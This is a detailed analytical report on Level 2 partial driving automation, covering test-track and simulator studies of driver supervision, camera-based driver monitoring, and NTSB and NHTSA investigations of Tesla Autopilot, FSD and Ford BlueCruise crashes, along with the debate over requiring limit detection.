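In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments with automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. The drivers appeared attentive. After half an hour of uneventful driving behind another vehicle, that vehicle moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

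Reminders whenever drivers stopped supervising kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. This figure excludes the other 30 of the 106 drivers. The presentation *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, Volvo Cars, 2020) gives the same split, 21 who crashed and 55 who did not. A sample of 76 is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 39%.

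Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because the car had handled everything else. Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not correct that misunderstanding.

André Wiggerich of the German institute BASt repeated the situation with a comparison group in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. Twenty people used Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3 and nineteen drove the same car manually, all following a professional driver at up to 60 km/h. None had used such systems before. After 14 laps, the professional swerved around a dummy vehicle with about a second to spare.

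Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the dummy, and none of the 19 manual drivers did. With so few people, that difference could be chance (p = 0.079). The safety margins are stronger evidence. Wiggerich measured the shortest time to collision, which is how soon the car would have hit the target if it had kept the same speed. It averaged 1.3 seconds with Autopilot and 3.8 seconds without, and it fell below one second for half the Autopilot drivers and none of the manual drivers. Part of the gap may come from following distance, because Autopilot was on its closest setting while the manual drivers chose their own distance.

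Russell and colleagues also staged their two emergencies without any alert. In one, a car ahead swerved aside to reveal another that had braked from 40 to 20 mph. In the other, a safety driver with a hidden second steering wheel made the test car drift over the lane line. In 13 of the 96 cases, the driver had not reacted within six seconds, and the researchers stepped in. Several drivers who had not braked for the slow car were looking straight at it and said they wanted to "see what the car would do".

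Drivers who waited were often right to, because the adaptive cruise control could slow down for the car ahead. But being right gives a driver one more reason to wait next time, when the vehicle ahead may be one that the system ignores. Afterwards, the drivers looked at the road more and held the wheel more, but their stated trust in the steering did not fall significantly.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (May 2026), Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues measured both when drivers saw a hazard and when they acted on it. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, manually and with hands-free Level 2, by day and after dark. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when they first looked at each hazard. For all three hazards that required action, drivers looked at about the same moment in both modes but braked or steered later when Level 2 was on.

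| Hazard | First action in manual driving | First action with Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping out from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian stepping out from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

At 30 mph, a car travels roughly 9 to 14 metres during a delay of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Manual drivers tended to ease off when a pedestrian approached the kerb, while supervising drivers waited to see whether the pedestrian would cross. Complacency is very unlikely to be the cause, because each drive lasted nine minutes, something happened about every minute, and the researchers had explained that the system could not detect hazards. The delay may be part of supervising, because a person who is not already operating the controls needs a reason to start.

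### Limits with a warning and limits without

It is hard to establish whether a warning would have helped these drivers, because most experiments study only limits that the car warns about or only limits that it doesn't. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, four BMW engineers (Witt, Raisch and colleagues) compared the two directly on a motorway in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat could make the car drift towards the hard shoulder while the participant's hands were off the wheel. The first drift came with an urgent sound and a visual alert, and the second had no warning.

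The 18 drivers whose videos survived reacted significantly faster to the first drift. But both groups of reactions took only 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and every driver steered back in time, although several put a wheel over the line. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention and no other vehicle was close. The result therefore shows that attentive drivers can manage a sudden steering error without a warning. It does not show how drivers looking at a phone would react, and they are the ones a warning might help most.

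Nobody crashed in either condition, so the experiment can't show whether warnings prevent crashes. The track tests suggest that late warnings may not always be enough. In Wiggerich's study, the Tesla issued a forward collision warning and began emergency braking if the driver had not reacted early enough, but three drivers still hit the dummy. The newest detectors also give little notice. With the one that Liang and colleagues tested, the slowest driver in Phoenix would have used nearly all the warning time just to begin steering.

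Some drivers fail to take over even after an early alert. Russell and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe a simulator experiment by Banks and Stanton in which drivers travelling at 70 mph received a combined visual and auditory alert to take over. Nearly a quarter failed to regain control of the car. Banks and Stanton attributed much of the trouble to a confusing display, which left drivers unsure whether they or the car was driving.

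Drivers generally do worse in simulator studies than they did in Phoenix. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports an experiment with 32 drivers whose car reached its steering limit in a bend, as the test cars around Lake Constance did. All 32 moved into the oncoming lane. They had to get their hands to the wheel before they could steer, and their steering reaction times ranged from 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. These times are not much longer than the slowest in Phoenix. The outcome was much worse largely because a bend leaves less room than a straight motorway with an empty shoulder.

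Reaction time alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied how much drivers' responses vary when the steering fails without warning. The paper's model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A driver with average reactions may be safe where a slower one is not, so a warning that helps only average drivers would miss the people most likely to crash.

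### Whether drivers come to wait for the warning

Critics of limit detection at Level 2 worry that a driver who nearly always gets a warning will stop watching for situations that the system can't handle and doesn't warn about. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing while it is silent. Good warnings should increase both, and reliance is dangerous if the software fails to detect a situation it can't handle.

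A simulator study by Merat and Jamson, which Russell and colleagues review, provides some evidence of such reliance. The car steered and controlled its speed, and an alarm sounded in critical situations. Drivers responded later than in manual driving, and most braked only after the alarm. Merat and Jamson did not establish whether drivers were deliberately waiting for the alarm or had not noticed the danger.

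In interviews after the drives in Phoenix, four of the 18 drivers said they believed that the system would always give an early warning when they had to intervene, and eight thought that the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving. Yet all 18 promptly corrected the car when it drifted without a warning. A mistaken belief about warnings did not stop attentive drivers from reacting when the car was visibly leaving its lane, though it might well affect how attentive they are after a month.

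The announced drift always came first, so practice should have made drivers quicker to respond to the silent one, but they were slower. The simplest explanation is that the alert sped them up. But some may have learned from the first drift to expect an alert and hesitated when none came. To tell these explanations apart, Witt and colleagues would have needed a group who met the silent drift first.

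None of these experiments gave one group of drivers weeks of reliable warnings and another group none, then exposed both to a silent failure, which is the comparison needed to resolve the dispute. Some recent designs are also unsuited to measuring complacency. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, every automated drive in the simulator contained a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle. This is a good way to study how people intervene, but participants soon have reason to expect failures, unlike a commuter whose car has worked well for months.

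For now, the idea that warnings make drivers more reliant is an inference from how people treat other automation. The inference is fairly strong, since drivers who trust the steering and cruise control after a few good hours have no obvious reason to treat the alarm differently. None of these studies measured how large the effect is, or whether it outweighs the benefit to drivers who were not watching anyway.

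### False alarms

A detector that raises false alarms might have the opposite effect, and most alerts from a general-purpose detector could be false because the events it is meant to detect are rare. In a simulator study, Bliss and Acton used collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and participants knew the figure beforehand. Those with less reliable alarms responded to them less often and less appropriately.

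Yet the drivers with the 50% alarm had fewer collisions than those whose alarm was always right. They checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving, while the group with the perfect alarm seemed to swerve more carelessly over time. The participants had accurate information about their alarm's reliability, which car owners hardly ever do, so the result doesn't show that bad alarms are safer. But it fits the worry about reliance, and it means that people who respond to an alarm more often do not necessarily crash less.

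Lees and Lee compared false alarms, for which drivers could see no cause, with unnecessary alarms, which were triggered by a real event that turned out not to be dangerous. False alarms reduced trust, but drivers who got many unnecessary alarms trusted the system as much as drivers who got only correct ones, and they slowed down more in response.

This is encouraging for some kinds of limit detection. If the car warns that low sun is dazzling its cameras, the driver can see why, even if nothing is in the way. If it gives an alert because a network classifies a clear, ordinary road as unfamiliar, the driver would see no reason for it and would probably soon discount such alerts. However, both experiments concerned collision warnings and are about twenty years old. Their results may not apply to somebody supervising a Level 2 feature, who has less to do and might welcome a reason to look up,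 or might find the interruptions more annoying.

False alarms are worse if the car acts on them forcefully. In the second half of the experiment with the bend, the car braked hard for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers could not override it by pressing the accelerator. Half of the 32 had already read a description of the system worded like a real owner's manual.

### Hands off the wheel

Hands-free Level 2 systems have been on sale in the United States for years, and BMW received approval for one in Germany in 2023. The evidence conflicts on whether drivers react more slowly with their hands off the wheel. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested drivers with a system that failed without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the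 lane boundary.

A large German project came to the opposite conclusion. The engineering company fka and its academic partners ran a field test around Munich, four simulator experiments and a user survey between August 2021 and November 2022. According to fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), drivers with hands-free systems took no longer than drivers with hands-on systems to intervene at the system's limits, and they watched the road at least as much. The German carmakers' association, whose members wanted to sell hands-free systems, paid for the work.

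Both results may be right, though funding is one reason for caution. In the German project, the hands-free systems monitored the driver's gaze and the hands-on systems monitored the hands, so the comparison changed two things at once. fka credits the gaze monitoring with making up for the extra distance the hands have to travel. A hands-free system without a good camera might do much worse. In a French simulator study that the Department for Transport describes, hands-free drivers felt less attentive, responded later and strayed further into other lanes.

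Reaction times also can't be compared across these experiments. Drivers in Phoenix also had their hands off the wheel, but they reacted within 1.5 seconds rather than 8.5. The failure in Hussain and colleagues' experiment must have developed slowly, since hands-on drivers could react after 3.7 seconds and still be in their lane. A driver with a hand on the wheel may feel a gradual drift before seeing it, whereas any attentive driver would notice a sudden lurch.

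### What driver monitoring detects

Early driver monitoring checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* describes the European steering rules that applied until hands-free driving arrived. Under these rules, a driver who let go of the wheel got a visual warning after 15 seconds and a sound or vibration after 30, and the feature switched off after 60. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 1.9 kilometres in that minute. Measuring force on the wheel is also a weak test of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message.

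Cameras are better at this. BMW's test car in Phoenix issued a first alert when the driver had looked away for three to five seconds, issued an urgent one four seconds later, and began braking to a standstill after another four seconds. Such a camera can catch a driver who is texting or falling asleep, which is very useful. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures* cites evidence from simulators and real roads that non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs) that draw the driver's eyes away lead to poorer responses in an emergency.

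The drivers who hit the stationary car in the experiments by Victor and colleagues had their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel, so they would have passed any check of hand and eye position. Wiggerich notes that monitoring in production cars can assess only where a driver's hands and eyes are, not whether the driver has understood the situation. Some researchers have measured attention from brain signals in a simulator, but few people would wear electrodes on their scalp for everyday driving.

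In a simulator experiment with 91 people, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology included a version that reversed the usual roles. The human drove, and the computer took over, without announcing it, only when an eye tracker detected distraction. The idea is that drivers can't grow dependent on a backup they don't know is active, and won't lose trust over false alarms they never notice.

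Goodridge (2026) defines driver readiness as the probability that the driver will intervene successfully when they have to take over. A camera can't read this probability off one person's face, but researchers can estimate it for a group by staging an emergency and counting how many drivers avoid a collision. Wiggerich proposes to rate Level 2 systems this way, using an industry code of practice under which 20 representative drivers all have to avoid the collision. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, the chance that all 20 would do so is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so a pass is reasonable evidence that at least 85% can. Autopilot failed that test with three collisions. A system that passed could still have a limit that up to 15% of drivers would not handle in time.

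## What crash and defect investigations found

Two US agencies have investigated crashes in which a Level 2 car and its driver both missed the same hazard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to make them. NHTSA, the regulator, can treat a design as defective and seek a recall. In every Level 2 crash it has investigated, the NTSB has named the driver's inattention as a cause and has also asked whether the car should have been operating there or in that way.

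### Two lorries crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The car hit the side of the trailer without braking, killing Brown. According to Teslarati, Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a brightly lit sky. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. It had detected force from Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, according to the NTSB's 2026 report on the Ford crashes.

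The trailer was difficult for the software to detect. If the cameras could not separate it from the sky, the image probably contained no sign that anything was missing. The type of road was much easier to recognise. Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways, where traffic does not cross, and a map would have shown that this was a different kind of road. In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2021) pointed out that Level 2 systems could already determine the car's location and whether the road suited them. The software could therefore have recognised that it was outside its operational design domain (ODD) well before the lorry appeared.

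In 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers (BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo) build in safeguards to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a method for checking that the carmakers had done so. By February 2021, the NTSB had rated every carmaker's response acceptable except Tesla's, and had rated NHTSA's unacceptable too.

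In a very similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB found that the driver had not been supervising Autopilot properly and that NHTSA's failure to develop the checking method had contributed to the crash.

Neither crash proves that a driver without Autopilot would have seen the lorry. But a map check would have kept Autopilot off on both roads without having to recognise a lorry.

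### Mountain View

In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the barrier at the point where an exit ramp splits off. The driver, who had been playing a game on a phone, was killed. Autopilot was supposed to work on that motorway, so checking the car's location against a map would not have helped.

Here the software apparently treated the wrong strip of road as its lane. The available findings don't establish that it had any internal sign of a problem. Comparison with an accurate, detailed lane map might have exposed the error, if the car had carried one.

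The NTSB therefore focused more on the driver. In 2017 it had already asked the six carmakers for a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. After the Mountain View crash, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to require such monitoring. It also wanted government crash-avoidance tests to include common roadside obstacles, such as the safety hardware this car had hit.

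SAE International's J3016 relies on Level 2 drivers to watch the road, but the organization did not take part in developing a test of whether cars keep them watching. NHTSA had told NTSB investigators that SAE International showed little interest in helping to write the standards. In 2026 the NTSB closed its request to SAE International after receiving no response.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to investigate Autopilot again. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's first investigation, between June 2016 and January 2017, had not looked thoroughly at how drivers misused the system, what would happen if they kept using it outside its ODD, or whether Tesla's driver monitoring worked.

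### Tesla's reply to the NTSB

Tesla rejected the premise of the 2017 recommendation. It told the NTSB that "ODD limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. The NTSB answered that this contradicted J3016, which treats the ODD of a Level 2 feature as limited.

The NTSB was right that a Level 2 feature has an operational design domain (ODD). But if Tesla meant only that the software need not enforce the ODD, its position is consistent with J3016.

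The NTSB's case for safeguards, however, does not depend on J3016. It argued that drivers had used Autopilot on unsuitable roads despite being told to choose suitable ones, that people had died, and that the car could have prevented this.

NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop the checking method and would instead use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". The NTSB called this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur.

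A Tesla that lets its driver use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic is performing as designed, so an agency looking only for departures from the design, as the wording of NHTSA's reply to the NTSB suggests, would find nothing wrong. Under NHTSA's broader 2016 enforcement guidance, a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately account for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver must take over again. NHTSA's later Tesla investigations are closer to that guidance than to the reply.

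### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating why Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on the road. The NTSB had examined one such crash, in which a Tesla hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California, in 2018. CBT News' *U.S. safety regulators scrutinize changes to Tesla's autonomous vehicles* describes a July 2023 letter in which NHTSA asked Tesla for the date and details of every change to the system. By then, investigators had looked into more than 30 crashes since 2016, in which at least 14 people died.

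Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The stated problem was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued an over-the-air software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts.

The recall addressed the driver's part in the failure, but it did not require Autopilot to detect a parked fire engine or to warn that it might miss one. The update did include some limit detection, because the software increased its checks on the driver when the car was away from a motorway or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. But drivers could still use the feature on those roads, so the update did less than the NTSB had asked for in 2017.

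NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. It had learned of further crashes in cars with the update, and its own early tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

### Sun, fog and dust

NHTSA's first defect investigation into limit detection itself concerned Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million cars after four reported crashes in poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 cars.

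NHTSA first set out to assess how well FSD detected poor visibility and responded to it. The engineering analysis is narrower, focusing on whether the "degradation detection system" recognises that the cameras are impaired and alerts the driver with enough time to respond. NHTSA therefore alleges that the software fails to detect when its cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately, not that the inability to see through fog is itself a defect.

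Tesla developed this detection system when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, a fatal crash occurred on 28 November 2023, Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, and Tesla began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

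NHTSA had by then identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

One might expect that combination in a car that has only cameras, because the detection system depends on the same washed-out image that hides the vehicle ahead.

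Tesla estimated that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Affecting a crash could mean anything from preventing it to sounding an alert half a second earlier. The estimate suggests that the original system could have been improved. Tesla identified no likely effect in the other six crashes, which suggests that even the revised detector would have made no difference in most of the nine.

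In its opening summary for the engineering analysis, published under the same title, NHTSA extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In addition to the nine, it listed six more recent incidents that might be related and that it intended to analyse. NHTSA has not concluded that these six have the same cause.

NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying every relevant crash in a uniform way. The count is also of little use for comparing the risk of FSD in fog with that of a person driving, because NHTSA has not published how far the cars travelled in such conditions. It has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare.

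NHTSA has published little about what the nine drivers were doing. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Drivers can't see some impairments from their seats. Electrek describes condensation forming between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, which the driver would notice only by looking at the camera feed.

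### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's letter of 2 July contains 24 requests. The one that attracted attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects it to Tesla's decision to remove radar. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. Without those records, the title does not establish what Tesla's engineers had concluded, or when.

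In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has also asked why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A silent yellow message is a poor way to alert a driver who isn't looking at the screen, though it may be adequate for one who is.

Tesla may have had a respectable reason, such as too many false alarms. NHTSA has asked separately about changes that Tesla made to reduce false detections, and the unnecessary braking they caused, in poor visibility. It wants to know whether those changes also made the software miss more real cases. For two versions of the detection software, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it has requested:

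- the numbers of correct alerts, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences;
- the threshold at which the software reacts;
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust.

These figures could be used to calculate how many alerts are real in a car on sale, but only if the test examples resemble ordinary driving. NHTSA also asked how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the software recognising it, the alert, and FSD switching itself off. If Tesla has measured those intervals, they should show whether a driver has any time to act after the alert.

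NHTSA has also asked Tesla to list the poor-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. It excluded conditions that the car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on.

The letter quotes Tesla's public statements about the same conditions. Elon Musk, replying to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's 2020 list for California included bad weather. The software has changed a lot since then, but a driver who believes the recent posts has little reason to take over when fog appears.

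Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the false braking. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, which would be by September 2027 for this one. The agency then either closes the case or seeks a recall. It does not appear to have done either by early December 2026.

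A separate investigation, PE25012, concerns FSD running red lights and crossing into opposing lanes. It covered 58 incidents at the time of Electrek's report. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks whether the car adequately warns the driver of what it is about to do. This is a different problem from blinded cameras, since a driver may see a red light and still not know that the car is about to drive through it.

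The visibility case is limited as a precedent because NHTSA has defined the defect as a failure of a detection system that Tesla chose to fit. A carmaker with no such system could not have exactly this defect. NHTSA could still argue that the carmaker's car posed an unreasonable risk, but it would have to make that argument from the beginning.

### Two stationary cars and Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, has a hands-free mode that works only on approved motorways, which Ford calls Blue Zones. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB published its report on both crashes in March 2026.

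| | San Antonio, Texas, 24 February | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 9.48 pm, motorway with roadside lighting | 3.16 am, motorway roadworks |
| Ford's speed | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| In the way | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota in the left lane |
| Line of sight at that speed | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, less any time when traffic blocked the view |
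| Ford driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol, and probably using a phone |
| Last alert about attention | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None by car or driver | None by car or driver |

Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors had never registered as moving, when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Ford did this for the usual reason, which is that signs and bridges can cause false alarms, and these become more likely at high speed and long range. That is a good reason, but Ford did not mention the cut-off in the owner's manual.

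Automatic emergency braking is a separate system. Ford wrote in the manual that it works up to the car's maximum speed. It brakes only when the combined radar and camera data give it high confidence that something is in the way. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

Two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. It registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 49 feet. The camera had still not detected a threat, so the signal probably came from the radar. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the confidence was too low for it to request emergency braking.

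A plausibility check is meant to expose this kind of disagreement between sensors. But the disagreement came far too late to be useful, and the software resolved it by not braking. A lower threshold would have helped only if the radar had detected the Hyundai earlier, and the car recorded too little data to show whether it had.

The software could have recognised one limit from the car's speed alone, without detecting the Hyundai. Ford had deliberately designed the cruise control not to slow down for any stopped vehicle above 65 mph. It could have capped hands-free driving at that speed or alerted the driver when the car exceeded it. A cap would have prevented hands-free driving at speeds where this restriction applied, but the car might still not have stopped, because the cruise control would still have had to recognise the obstacle.

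In Philadelphia, the car also had evidence of the roadworks. The NTSB thought its camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs. Ford sold a version of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but did not require drivers to use it with BlueCruise, and the driver had apparently not switched it on. Even if she had, she could have set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. The car could then have approached the Hyundai at 65 mph, the speed above which it did not respond to stationary vehicles.

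Both cars were on approved roads, so the map check had worked but did not prevent either crash. The NTSB still praised Ford for restricting the hands-free mode to approved roads, as it had asked other makers to do in 2017. The hands-on mode has no such restriction and works at up to 113 mph.

#### The drivers, and how the camera misjudged them

The driver in San Antonio had been looking for directions to a charging station. He looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, but Ford's monitoring system measured only how long each look away lasted. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for one second in total, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less, and each glance reset the timer for the next alert.

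In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A still image showed her holding an object that resembled a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone there. The system consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen.

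These failures resemble those researchers have staged on test tracks, where a driver can look attentive and still not respond. They also weaken a common argument for leaving limit detection out of Level 2, that a camera will make sure the driver is watching. Ford's camera was better than a steering-wheel sensor, but it still failed to detect that two drivers were not watching the road.

The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the Ford drivers, who were distracted and relied too heavily on the automation. In San Antonio, it named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing cause, whereas in Philadelphia it named the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise. The difference seems sensible, because at 45 mph the Philadelphia driver could have seen the Hyundai for nearly eight seconds, and the warning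 and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

#### What the NTSB recommended in 2026

The NTSB made six new recommendations, but none was specifically for an alert when a Level 2 system reaches a limit. It asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, to restrict speeding according to what the system can handle, and to make the driver monitoring count repeated short glances and detect a phone held in front of the driver. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on known system limitations, including maximum speeds. The other three recommendations, addressed to NHTSA, concern driver monitoring, data recording and crash notification.

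The NTSB thus prefers keeping a system out of situations it cannot handle, and keeping the driver involved, to relying on a last-second warning. Its figures help to explain why. If a car doing 74 mph started to brake hard 146 feet from a stationary vehicle, just enough distance to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. Automatic braking can therefore save lives at a distance where an alert would leave a distracted driver almost no time to respond.

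AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* quotes Ford as saying it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford also pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers.

NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two crashes. In January 2025 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-E cars. Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA could seek a recall if it concluded that the way BlueCruise handles stationary vehicles is a defect.

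### Why the crash counts are hard to compare

Tesla is prominent in these investigations partly because its cars report crashes well. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total, mostly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Nine other makers had each reported fewer than ten.

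Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators called. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many Level 2 crashes, so a small number of reported crashes from one maker is weak evidence that its system is safer.

The NTSB wants every new Level 2 car to notify its maker of a serious crash and to record what the automation was doing, including any alerts it gave. No federal rule requires either. Neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help in retrieving the data.

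## Should a Level 2 system have to recognise its limits? The arguments

After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB asked for better driver monitoring, automatic braking and limits on speed, but not for an alert when a Level 2 feature meets something it can't handle. There are at least seven arguments about whether to require such alerts, four against and three in favour. The people who make these arguments rarely state them in full, so one has to infer some of the premises from owner's manuals, testimony and design documents.

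### The driver's job

comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, puts the case against a requirement most plainly. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, it asks three things: the driver must always pay attention, the driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Developers who modify the software should also remember that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option". Tesla took a similar view when it told the NTSB that the driver determines where Autopilot may operate. Spelled out, the argument is:

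1. At Level 2, the driver's job is to notice and deal with whatever the feature does not handle.
2. A driver who does this job does not need the software to notice as well.
3. Drivers do this job well enough.
4. Therefore, a Level 2 feature is safe without limit detection, and nobody should require it.

The statement about the driver's job is true by definition. It shows that a feature without limit detection can still be Level 2, so the definition does not require limit detection. The conclusion that safety does not require it either also depends on drivers doing the job well enough, and a definition cannot establish how people behave. As Koopman notes in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, a feature that does only the minimum for Level 2 is unlikely to be acceptably safe.

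The track experiments, in which some drivers watched an obstacle and hit it anyway, are strong evidence against the claim. Those drivers may have been at fault, since the researchers had told them to supervise, but blaming a driver after a crash does not protect anyone else on the road. According to the NTSB, the people who died in both Ford crashes were the drivers of the stopped vehicles. The two drivers who had failed to supervise had minor injuries.

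comma.ai concedes part of this in *Safety*, its guidance for openpilot, which calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient". What it adds is a cap on how sharply the car can steer, not limit detection. The company also points out that openpilot's functional safety does not depend on its neural network. That is a real advantage, because engineers can check a small piece of conventional code much more thoroughly than a network. But functional safety concerns malfunctions. If the network works as built and does not register a lorry, the car's safety still depends mainly on the driver.

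### What the software can know

Someone who accepts that drivers supervise badly may still think that limit detection cannot help them:

1. Software has to recognise a scenario before it can warn the driver about it.
2. Recognising a scenario takes the same ability as handling it.
3. In an unhandled scenario, the feature lacks that ability.
4. Therefore, software cannot warn drivers about the scenarios it cannot handle.

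Ford came close to this position when it told investigators that it would not expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle when travelling at high speed at night. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision warning and emergency braking could handle.

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, in Tesla's American owner's manual, gives ten examples of situations that may require the driver to intervene and calls them "only a fraction of the possible scenarios" in which the car may behave unexpectedly. The car can swerve suddenly even when conditions appear normal. If Tesla can't list all these situations, its engineers can't write a check for each one.

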